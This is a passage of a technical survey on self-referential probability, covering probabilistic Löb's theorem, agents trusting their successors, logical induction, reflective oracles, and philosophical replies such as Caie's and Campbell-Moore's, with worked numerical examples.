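qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, had hoped that a probabilistic Löb's theorem would determine the values of truth-tellers, and tried to derive one. Let M be equivalent to "if P('M') > 0, then P('the bridge is safe') = 1". If P(M) is above 0, the learner is certain that P('M') is above 0. It must then give positive probability to P('the bridge is safe') being 1, and by the closed-interval form of the scheme, the bridge really does have probability 1.

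We have just shown that if P(M) > 0, the learner is certain that the bridge is safe. The learner can't use this apparent proof of M to conclude that the bridge is safe, as the classical argument would, because it would need exact knowledge of its own probabilities to see that it has satisfied M. Unless it was already certain that the bridge was safe, it gives M probability 0, even though what M describes is true of it. The post accepts this to avoid the paradox.

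Because Löb's theorem fails here, the learner can trust itself in a way that pure logic rules out. For every φ, a learner that satisfies the scheme gives probability at least 0.9 to "if P('φ') is above 0.9, then φ".

- If P(φ) is above 0.9, the learner is certain that the condition holds, so the conditional has the same probability as φ.
- If P(φ) is below 0.9, the learner is certain that the condition is false, so the conditional has probability 1.
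- If P(φ) is exactly 0.9, the conditional is false only if φ is, which has probability 0.1.

This self-trust gives the learner confidence in only one sentence at a time. A learner that assigns probability 0.95 to each of 100 independent claims assigns only about 0.006 to all of them being true. The self-trust also doesn't extend to a successor that has learned something new, which would again require dated symbols.

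Proof causes trouble again if the learner tries to connect it with probability. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their basic system can prove that everything it proves has probability 1, even though the system has a rule for inferring that φ has probability 1 once it has proved φ. Any such extension proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so if it also proved that its theorems have probability 1, it could conclude that 0 = 1 isn't a theorem. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove the conditional version, that φ has probability 1 given that the system proves φ.

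### From self-trust to trust in a successor

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that Armstrong removed an obstacle but didn't prove that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors, and they give some preliminary results of this kind. In their sense, an agent trusts another agent, or its later self, if it wouldn't modify that agent given the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to change it.

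Their theorems are about updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before making your observations. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10, but committing beforehand to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. An agent that will refuse after heads therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss, while an updateless agent pays without needing to be modified.

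In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete plan for all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that payoffs depend only on how it behaves, because for any plan that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in advance. A useful form of trust has to extend to choices that one can't yet predict.

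Under an older version of the theory, an agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you choose between a red and a green button twice, and the experimenter erases your memory of the first choice before the second. You receive $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If you are more than two thirds confident that your other choice is red, you will press red, even though pressing green both times would pay more. An agent like this has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly prefers to do so if it knows its own decision rule, expects no such coordination failures, and can change only one later choice with each modification. The result also requires a fairness condition and an assumption about foresight.

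The foresight assumption is that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it may not know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that a small error in this foresight carries over to the conclusion without growing, so an agent whose estimate is off by at most 0.1 prefers self-modification by at most 0.1. The problem disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

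The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that the framework of the 2013 draft could handle these without contradiction, and that using it would improve their theorem. But because no machine can run that framework, they think the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic. For a realistic agent, they start instead from logical induction, whose probabilities may be incoherent at any given time but improve with further calculation. According to the LessWrong page *Löb's theorem*, the obstacle to trusting successors was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important once logical induction was available.

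## How can a computable reasoner learn to handle such sentences?

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a computable learner that learns to handle sentences about its own probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to statements one has neither proved nor disproved.

### Prices and traders

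For every sentence φ, there is an imaginary share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The learner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share that day. Meanwhile, a slow mechanical process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A good learner should give theorems high prices long before this process publishes them.

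A trader is a rule that places an order each day to buy some shares and sell others, in amounts that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. *Logical Induction* considers only efficient traders, whose order for day n can be computed in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, we consider every assignment of truth values to sentences that agrees with the theorems published by that day and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the trader a possible net worth. The trader exploits the learner if these possible net worths, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

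For example, suppose the learner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem is published, and after that it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but decides neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

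A learner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits it. Bayesians have long argued that a rational reasoner's probabilities should never lead it to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. A limited learner can't meet that standard, because anyone who knows a theorem it doesn't know can offer it such a set. The criterion allows such losses as long as no efficient method can repeat them indefinitely.

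This condition implies, among other things, that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limits of the prices form a coherent P. The condition also constrains prices long before the limit. Suppose a fast program prints one theorem a day, and the proofs are so long that the published list falls further and further behind. The learner's price for the nth theorem on day n still tends to $1 as n grows. And if no efficient method can predict the far digits of π, the learner's price for the claim that a digit is a 7, before it has time to calculate that digit, tends to 10 cents for digits farther and farther out.

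### Finding prices that traders can't beat

The traders' orders depend on today's prices, and the learner has to choose those prices so that the orders gain almost nothing. For some traders this is impossible. One example is a trader that bets on the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", buying one share if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. This trader profits at any price. Its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents, and the same jump ruled out exact self-knowledge for the sentence G.

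*Logical Induction* therefore requires the size of each order to vary continuously with the prices. In effect, a trader's orders can depend on prices only to a limited precision. If a trader buys a share at one price and sells it at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

The learner finds its prices in four steps.

1. It combines the traders into one large trader. On day n it includes the first n efficient traders on a fixed list, with a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget. It scales down a copy's orders where necessary so that the copy can't lose more than its budget. It also gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
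2. For any list of prices, consider the following adjustment. Add to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. The adjustment is continuous because the orders are.
3. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.
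4. These prices may not be fractions. The learner searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth values turn out to be.

The combined trader gains less than $1 over all days. If any efficient trader exploited the learner, a copy with a large enough budget would do so too, and the combined trader would gain without limit. So no efficient trader exploits the learner. A machine can carry out every step, although the search in step 4 is far too slow for practical use.

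The 2013 proof about approximate self-knowledge used Kakutani's theorem in a similar way. A machine can find the solution here because each day's order involves only finitely many sentences and an approximate solution is enough.

### A sentence about today's price

For any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence for each day n with

Gₙ ↔ Pₙ('Gₙ') < p.

The paradox-resistance theorem in *Logical Induction* is that Pₙ(Gₙ) tends to p as n grows.

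Suppose p is 0.8 and a trader orders 10 × (0.8 − price) shares of Gₙ on day n, where a negative number means selling.

| Price of Gₙ on day n | Order | Gₙ is | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | buys 1 share | true | $0.30 |
| 0.79 | buys 0.1 | true | $0.021 |
| 0.80 | none | false | none |
| 0.81 | sells 0.1 | false | $0.081 |
| 0.90 | sells 1 share | false | $0.90 |

The trader's orders vary continuously with the price, and it gains at every price except 0.8. The published theorems eventually settle each Gₙ, because PA can check the calculation of that day's price. If the trader also keeps its total unsettled bets below a fixed limit, its risk is limited, so it would exploit any learner whose price for Gₙ kept straying from 0.8 by more than some fixed amount.

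So the price must approach 0.8, but it can't stay at exactly 0.8. If it did, every Gₙ would be false, and a trader that sold one share a day would gain 80 cents each time. If the price were always slightly below 0.8, every Gₙ would be true, and a trader that bought one share a day would gain about 20 cents each time. The price has to fall on both sides of 0.8, so close to it that no trader can predict which side.

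*Logical Induction* also proves a theorem about r, the fraction of these sentences that have been true so far. A trader that has bought one share of each at about 80 cents has gained about r − 0.8 per share, and one that has sold them has gained about 0.8 − r. According to the theorem, r comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. The theorem doesn't guarantee that r converges, but if r does, its limit is 0.8. The same holds for any infinite selection of days made by an efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices. The rule "days on which the price is below 0.8" would select only true sentences, but it isn't allowed because it isn't continuous.

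*Logical Induction* compares the learner to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, which gives you reason to expect it to be false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80%, which gives you reason to expect it to be true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't predict the scanner's reading.

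Being impossible to exploit doesn't make the learner as accurate as it could be, as a calculation worked out here shows. If the price is close to 0.8 and 80% of the sentences are true, the average squared error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

A learner that priced Gₙ at 0.799 every day would make every Gₙ true and have a squared error of only about 0.04. But traders could profit by buying from it every day, so it wouldn't be a logical inductor. With a threshold of 0.5, the conflict between low error and preventing such exploitation disappears, because a price just below 0.5 has a squared error of about 0.25, the same as a price near 0.5 when half the sentences are true.

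A logical inductor also has a computable version of the approximate self-knowledge from the 2013 draft. The result applies to any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write out, and any two bounds a and b. On day n, the learner assigns a probability close to 1 to "Pₙ('φₙ') is between a and b" if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between the bounds by a small margin, and a probability close to 0 if it lies outside them by that margin. Both the margin and the error shrink to 0 as n grows. The 2013 scheme made the learner certain of such facts from the start, but a logical inductor has to learn them, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day.

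### The learner's later self as teacher

The teacher can also be the learner itself on some later day, such as day 2n, with W(φ) as its price for φ on that day. *Logical Induction* proves that the difference between today's price for φₙ and today's expectation of W(φₙ) approaches zero as n grows. But the learner can agree with the teacher on average without trusting it, as the sentence μ, equivalent to W('μ') < 1/2, showed earlier.

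A stronger requirement would be that, given that W('φ') is above p, the learner's probability for φ is at least p. Like Simple Trust, this fails for μ, and a logical inductor's price for "μ, and W('μ') is at least 1/2" tends to 0. (Strictly, there is a new μ for each day n.)

The self-trust theorem replaces the sharp condition "W('φ') is above p" with a soft threshold. Let the test be 0 if W('φ') is at most p, rise steadily to 1 at p + δ, and stay at 1 beyond that. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

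expected value of (φ × test) ≥ p × expected value of the test,

apart from a shortfall that tends to 0 as n grows. The expectations are today's. The width δ must be positive, but it can be as small as we like and can shrink from day to day. If the test only took the values 0 and 1, dividing both sides by its expected value would give back the sharp requirement.

This example, which is not from the paper, shows what the softness achieves. Suppose the learner thinks W('μ') is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501. Given that W('μ') is above 0.5, μ is certainly false. Now suppose the test instead rises from 0 at 0.45 to 1 at 0.55.

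- If W('μ') is 0.499, μ is true and the test is 0.49.
- If W('μ') is 0.501, μ is false and the test is 0.51.

The expected value of the test is 0.5, and the expected value of μ × test is 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, which meets the theorem's minimum of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. The soft test gives almost equal weight to the cases in which μ is true and false, whereas the sharp condition selects exactly the case in which μ is false.

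The softness does not help if the teacher's numbers are further apart. Here is the same calculation for three pairs of equally likely numbers.

| Possible values of W('μ') | Values of the test | Expected μ × test | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 or 0.501 | 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.245 | 0.225 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.225 |

With this test, the teacher's numbers must be within 0.005 of 1/2. A wider test would tolerate larger differences, but we would learn less from it about ordinary sentences. So the self-trust theorem depends on both the soft threshold and how the later self behaves. The traders force the later self to assign μ a probability extremely close to 1/2, but nothing forces an outside teacher to do the same.

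We can see this dependence by starting the soft threshold at exactly 0.5. The test is then above 0 only if μ is false, so μ × test is always 0. The theorem implies that the expected value of the test tends to 0, so the learner comes to expect that its later price for μ won't be noticeably above 0.5.

### Oracles that answer at random

Logical inductors avoid the paradox by making the traders imprecise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead keeps the questions precise and lets some of the answers be random.

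In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a machine can consult. The machines here return 0 or 1 and may also toss coins. The oracle accepts questions of the form "Does machine M return 1 with probability above p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

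Let M be a machine that queries the oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, another contradiction.
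- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and M returns 1 half the time. If M's query uses 0.8 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.2, so M returns 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for the corresponding sentence also approaches 0.8, but it does so by falling on either side of the threshold from day to day, whereas the oracle randomises a single answer.

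Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can be reflective for all such questions at once. As with the 2013 reflection scheme, the solution is not unique. A machine that asks the oracle about itself and repeats the answer may return 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, the same three values the scheme allows for the probabilistic truth-teller η.

A machine can use the oracle to estimate any other machine's probability of returning 1. It queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. This can reach any precision, but if the true probability equals one of the thresholds, the oracle's answer at that threshold doesn't reveal which side the probability is on.

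No ordinary machine can replace the oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose one could. Another machine N could then calculate, to within 1/6, the probability that this substitute answers yes to "Does N return 1 with probability above 1/2?" Let N return 0 if its estimate is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If N returns 0, the substitute must always answer no, but its probability of answering yes is at least 1/3. If N returns 1, the substitute must always answer yes, but its probability of doing so is less than 2/3. The argument doesn't apply to a true oracle, because N can get answers from it but can't calculate how likely each answer is.

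The oracle's randomness also doesn't let a yes-or-no teacher correctly answer λ, the sentence equivalent to "the teacher answers no to λ". A teacher that asks the oracle whether it will probably answer no, and then does the opposite, behaves like M and answers no half the time. Whichever answer it gives is wrong, just as it would be if the teacher tossed a coin.

### Reasoners that predict each other

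Fallenstein and colleagues designed their oracles for games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running it, neither program ever finishes. If one player could reliably predict a definite choice by the other, it would choose the winning response, and the other would then want to switch.

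Each player asks a reflective oracle which of its choices has the higher expected payoff, and follows the answer. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent solution is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. The earlier pair of sentences, "the teacher answers yes to B" (A) and "the teacher answers no to A" (B), has the same structure as Matching Pennies.

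These players know each other's programs, but a learner usually has to find out what its teacher is like. A Bayesian learner can do this if its prior gives positive probability to the teacher's actual behaviour. This is hard to guarantee if the teacher is also learning about the learner, because each needs hypotheses that include the other's behaviour, which depends on the other's own hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and for decades they could solve it only for narrow classes of strategies.

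Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve it with a reflective oracle, extending work from 2016 that one of them led. Their class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about which strategy in the class the other players are using. Even players that don't know the rules of the game can learn to play well against one another if they use Thompson sampling. In this method, a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. As the game goes on, it becomes ever more probable that no player could do more than slightly better by changing strategy.

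The original existence proof gave no method for finding a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that a suitable one is limit-computable, even when the machines can return more than two symbols. For each of the oracle's answer probabilities, a machine can produce successive guesses that approach the right value, but it can't compute how close they are.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to study AI agents that interact with other AI agents and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choices as evidence about agents that resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The same reasoning could apply to a teacher that closely resembles the learner. If the learner finds that it would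 answer no to λ in the teacher's place, it has evidence that the teacher will answer no, and therefore that λ is true.

Both papers present exact results about ideal reasoners. A reflective oracle answers correctly from the first question on, but a real machine can only make successive guesses at those answers, any of which may be wrong. A logical inductor's prices are actually computed, but the theorems about them describe what happens eventually.

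### A teacher that is someone else

An outside teacher needn't resemble the learner, and it may be careless or biased. A learner with a reflective oracle can predict such a teacher if one of its hypotheses describes the teacher as a machine, which may or may not have access to the oracle. A logical inductor can learn from the teacher's record without a hypothesis about the teacher as a whole.

*Logical Induction* illustrates this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy begins to trust new ones that he cannot prove. Similarly, if a teacher is an efficient program that asserts one sentence a day, and all its assertions are theorems of PA, the probability the learner assigns to each day's assertion tends to 1. If 99% of the assertions are theorems,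 PA refutes the rest, and no efficient method can pick out the errors, then the probability tends to 0.99.

The learner also comes to treat teacher-Liars correctly without a special rule. Suppose the teacher now answers yes or no, and for each day n let λₙ be equivalent to "the teacher answers no to λₙ". Since the teacher is an efficient program, the learner can run it to find the answer. Let θₙ be λₙ if the answer is no, and "not λₙ" if the answer is yes. PA proves every θₙ by checking the teacher's calculation, and an efficient program can write out the θₙ, so the probability the learner assigns to θₙ on day n tends to 1. The learner comes to believe the opposite of the teacher's answer on each λₙ, while still trusting the teacher about other sentences.

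The result depends on whether an efficient method can recognise the teacher-Liars. If none can, their only effect is to lower the probability that the reasoner assigns to each sentence the teacher accepts. If they make up a tenth of those sentences and the teacher is right about 99% of the others, that probability tends to 0.891, the same figure that conditioning gave earlier.

These results don't give a day by which the learner's prices must be reasonable. A learner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount in that time. We also can't calculate in general how long the learner will need, because doing so would let us decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no machine can do. Suppose a machine could calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which φ's price would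 stay within that margin of 1 if φ were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so for some small enough margin the price will be too low after the calculated day, which shows that φ isn't a theorem.

The teacher's record also helps only where the published theorems eventually prove or refute what the teacher asserts. A logical inductor over PA assigns the consistency of PA a probability that converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If a teacher with a perfect record asserts that PA is consistent, no trader can ever collect on a bet that the teacher is right, so the logical induction criterion doesn't require the probability to move towards 1. The same holds for every other sentence undecided in PA, and these are the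 mathematical questions where a teacher would help the learner most.

One way around this is to add the teacher's assertions to the axioms. *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor remains one after conditioning on further statements that are consistent with its theory. Assertions from an honest teacher that may stay silent meet this condition, but verdicts from a teacher that must answer yes or no do not. If PA can check that the teacher answered yes to λ, then PA refutes λ, so adding λ makes the axioms inconsistent. Even with an honest teacher, however, the learner trusts the new axioms because someone added them, and its experience can no longer correct that trust.

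## Should the logic or the rules of belief be weakened instead?

Logical induction and reflective oracles keep coherence as the ideal and allow small or random errors in what a reasoner knows about itself. Some philosophers would change the ideal instead. A coherent learner can't know its own probability for G, the sentence equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1/2". Perhaps rationality doesn't require coherence in such a case, or doesn't require the learner to have a single probability for G.

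### Incoherence as the rational response

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that a rational person may have incoherent probabilities for a sentence like G. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) describes Caie's example, in which Hiro considers the sentence "Hiro's probability for this sentence is not at least 1/2". As long as Hiro has a single probability for it, this sentence is the same as G. Caie assumes very little self-knowledge. If P(G) is at least 1/2, Hiro must be more than 50% confident that it is, and if P(G) isn't at least 1/2, he must be more than 50% confident that it isn't. Caie also treats G and "P('G') is not at least 1/2" as one proposition, so they have the same probability even if Hiro is incoherent.

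1. Suppose P(G) is not at least 1/2. Hiro is then more than 50% confident that it isn't, which means that P(G) is above 1/2. This is a contradiction.
2. So P(G) is at least 1/2, and Hiro is more than 50% confident that it is. This amounts to being more than 50% confident of "not G".
3. P(G) and P(not G) therefore add up to more than 1, which is incoherent.

Caie gives up coherence, because otherwise rationality would sometimes require people to be ignorant of their own opinions. Bowen finds Caie's alternative just as implausible, since it requires Hiro to be more than 50% confident of a sentence and at least 50% confident of its negation.

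Caie also argues from accuracy, which is surprising because philosophers normally use accuracy to defend coherence. Suppose you give rain probability 0.5 and "no rain" probability 1. Your total squared error is 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it doesn't. The coherent values 0.25 and 0.75 would lower these errors to 1.125 and 0.125. For any incoherent probabilities, some coherent ones have a lower error whatever the facts are.

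This comparison assumes that your probabilities don't affect the facts, but Hiro's probability for G determines whether G is true. If we account for this, the errors are as follows.

| P(G) | P(not G) | G is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

If Hiro is coherent, the lowest error he can achieve is 0.5. The lowest error he can achieve with incoherent beliefs is 0.25, and only by giving G probability 0.5 while being certain that G is false.

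Someone who chooses beliefs for their accuracy can sometimes gain accuracy by denying the obvious. Bowen discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she gives probability x to there being a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If she believes her eyes, each chance is 1/2, and her best option is to give each child probability 1/2, for a total squared error of 2.5. If she makes herself certain that no child is in front of her, all ten are sure to come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total error is only 1. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, not by what it causes. By that standard, Emily should believe her eyes. Hiro's probability of 0.5 also fits the world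 badly, because he knows his own probability and can work out that G is false.

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophical work, she argues that the failure of self-knowledge isn't due to coherence. She also argues that Caie's accuracy criterion itself leads to such failures, depends on how one scores errors, and conflicts with considerations about betting. Simple calculations illustrate the last two points. If overrating a falsehood counted twice as much as underrating a truth, Hiro's recommended probabilities would have an error of 0.5, and he could reduce it to about 0.26 by giving 0.49 to G and 0 to "not G". If Hiro followed Caie's advice, he would also pay a total of 1.50 for bets on both G and "not G", which together always pay exactly 1.

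Coherence wouldn't protect Hiro from every loss either. Someone who knows P(G) can always win at least 0.50 by betting against him on G, just as they can against a learner that copies the teacher's number for μ. Campbell-Moore (2016) suggests in *Self-referential probability* that people shouldn't bet according to their probabilities in such cases.

Caie's argument gives a learner no reason to be incoherent about a teacher-Liar. Whether λ is true depends on the teacher's answer and not on the learner's probabilities, so the usual argument for coherence applies to the learner. The teacher, however, is in Hiro's position. The sentence μ is equivalent to W('μ') < 1/2, so μ is false if the teacher gives it 1/2. If the teacher also gives 1 to "not μ", it is exactly right about the negation. A learner could then get the truth by asking about "not μ" instead of μ. But it would first have to recognise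 μ as a teacher-Liar, and then it could already work out the truth from the teacher's answer about μ.

### Probabilities built in stages

One could try to keep sentences like G out of the language. Campbell-Moore objects that an ordinary remark can become such a sentence if the facts are unfavourable, as Kripke argued about truth. Languages designed to block self-reference also have difficulty with harmless claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something", because such claims generalise over all sentences.

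Campbell-Moore instead extends Kripke's construction from truth to probability. She starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world has its ordinary facts and the weights the learner would give to the worlds if that one were actual. In her example, an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the learner only whether it is yellow. If it is, the learner gives the yellow world weight 1; otherwise, the learner gives the blue and red worlds weight 1/2 each.

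The evaluation of sentences then proceeds in stages.

1. Sentences that don't mention truth or probability get their ordinary truth values. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the other two.
2. The weights now settle "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2". It is true in the blue and red worlds and false in the yellow one.
3. This in turn settles "the learner is certain that the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2", which is also true in the blue and red worlds.

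The sentence "P('φ') is at least a" becomes true in a world once the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight of at least a. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have a total weight above 1 − a, because φ's probability can no longer reach a. For example, suppose the learner gives three worlds equal weight, and φ is true in one, false in another and unsettled in the third. Then "P('φ') is at least 0.3" is true, "P('φ') is at least 0.7" is false, and "P('φ') is at least 0.5" remains unsettled.

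As in Kripke's construction, the process eventually reaches a fixed point. If we begin with nothing settled, G has no truth value at that fixed point. Settling G requires settling whether its probability is at least 1/2, which requires settling G in enough worlds first. The construction therefore leaves P(G) anywhere between 0 and 1. Some sentences that contain G get a narrower range. When the ball isn't yellow, the probability of "G is true and the ball is blue" is between 0 and 1/2, since the sentence is false in the red world and unsettled in the blue one.

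Campbell-Moore then turns this partial evaluation into a classical interpretation by counting every unsettled statement of the form "P('φ') is at least a" as false. She defines "P('φ') is below a" as "the probability of 'not φ' is above 1 − a", so unsettled statements of this form count as false too. As a result, Caie's wording, "my probability for this sentence is not at least 1/2", is true, while the report's usual wording of G, "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2", is false. The learner's probability for each sentence still ranges from 0 to 1.

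The learner in the urn example is always certain of its own weights, so one might expect it to know its probabilities. Yet its probability for Caie's sentence is not at least 1/2, and it isn't certain of this. Campbell-Moore therefore states self-knowledge with a truth predicate:

if "P('φ') is at least a" is true, then the learner is certain that P('φ') is at least a,

and likewise for "P('φ') is not at least a". A sentence falls under the truth predicate only if the stages have settled it as true, so the principle requires nothing for Caie's sentence. She takes the idea from Johannes Stern, who proposed that principles about necessity should leave the step from a sentence to its quotation, and back, to a truth predicate. She presents it as another reply to Caie, because self-knowledge in this form is compatible with coherence. But the principle achieves this by exempting the very sentences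 that caused the conflict, so there is still a fact about the learner's probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

The construction also weakens coherence. Under Kleene's rules, "G or not G" is unsettled whenever G is, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1 although it is a logical truth. Campbell-Moore gives axioms for reasoning about these probabilities and proves them complete, but only with a rule that infers "every n has F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2), .... The construction doesn't provide conditional probabilities, which a learner needs to condition on a verdict. Campbell-Moore doubts that Kleene's rules can supply them and suggests trying supervaluations instead.

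The result for a teacher-Liar depends on how we represent the teacher. If the teacher's answer is an ordinary fact, like the colour of a ball, the first stage already settles λ, which is true in the worlds where the teacher answers no. A learner that has heard the answer gives weight only to worlds where the teacher gave that answer. It is therefore certain whether λ is true, just as it would be after conditioning, and does not need the later stages.

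We could instead represent the teacher as a second set of weights, since the construction allows for several reasoners. μ then stays unsettled, and both W(μ) and the learner's own probability for μ range from 0 to 1. This reasonably describes a teacher that never commits to a number for μ. Once a teacher has announced 0.6, however, μ is false, and the learner shouldn't leave it unsettled.

### Keeping classical logic and assuming less

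Cieśliński and colleagues keep classical logic and give every sentence a single probability. They look for axioms about P that are weak enough to be consistent. Their basic system contains:

- a standard theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, with its axiom schemas extended to formulas containing P;
- the requirement that each sentence has one probability, between 0 and 1;
- the requirement that a mathematical statement without P has probability 1 if and only if it holds;
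- the law that P(φ or ψ) is at least as high as P(φ) and as P(ψ);
- the law that P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ);
- the law that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ);
- Necessitation, the rule that anything the system proves has probability 1.

The third requirement describes a learner that makes no mathematical mistakes. The system requires much less about P itself. It has no rule that certainty implies truth and no axiom of self-knowledge. Cieśliński and colleagues also reject Regularity, the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1. They argue that one can be certain of a simple observation even though it might have been otherwise. One can add empirical facts to the system as premises but not as axioms, because Necessitation would then make the learner certain of all of them.

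The proof that the system is consistent shows how weak its axioms are. It starts from the guess that no sentence is true. It then evaluates every sentence on the assumption that P gives 1 to the sentences that are true under the current guess and 0 to the rest. The results become the next guess, and the process repeats. Under the first guess P(G) is 0, so G is true. Under the next guess P(G) is 1, so G is false, and G keeps alternating. The proof then extends the set of sentences that eventually stay true to a complete consistent theory, which must contain either G or "not G". P gives 1 to everything in this theory and 0 to everything else. If the theory contains G, the learner is certain of G and G is false. If it contains "not G", the learner is certain that G is false and G is true. The axioms allow both cases, even though the learner's error about G is as large as possible in each.

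Cieśliński and colleagues also prove that adding the axioms about P yields no new theorems of pure mathematics. The same method shows that the system is ω-consistent, unlike their stronger system, which has the Gaifman condition as an axiom. They regard ω-inconsistency as "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend the weaker system for testing principles about belief.

If we add a symbol W for the teacher's probabilities to the system, a learner with a separate teacher can prove that if W('μ') = 0.6, then μ is false. Necessitation makes the learner certain of this conditional, so conditioning on the verdict gives the right answer. The learner can also check whether a principle of trust has unwelcome consequences before adopting it. For example, Cieśliński and colleagues show that a learner bound by van Fraassen's Reflection can't be certain that its probabilities will stay the same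 until tomorrow if in fact they will. But the axioms don't help in choosing a value for G, or in deciding what number a teacher with no better option should give μ.

### Suspending judgment

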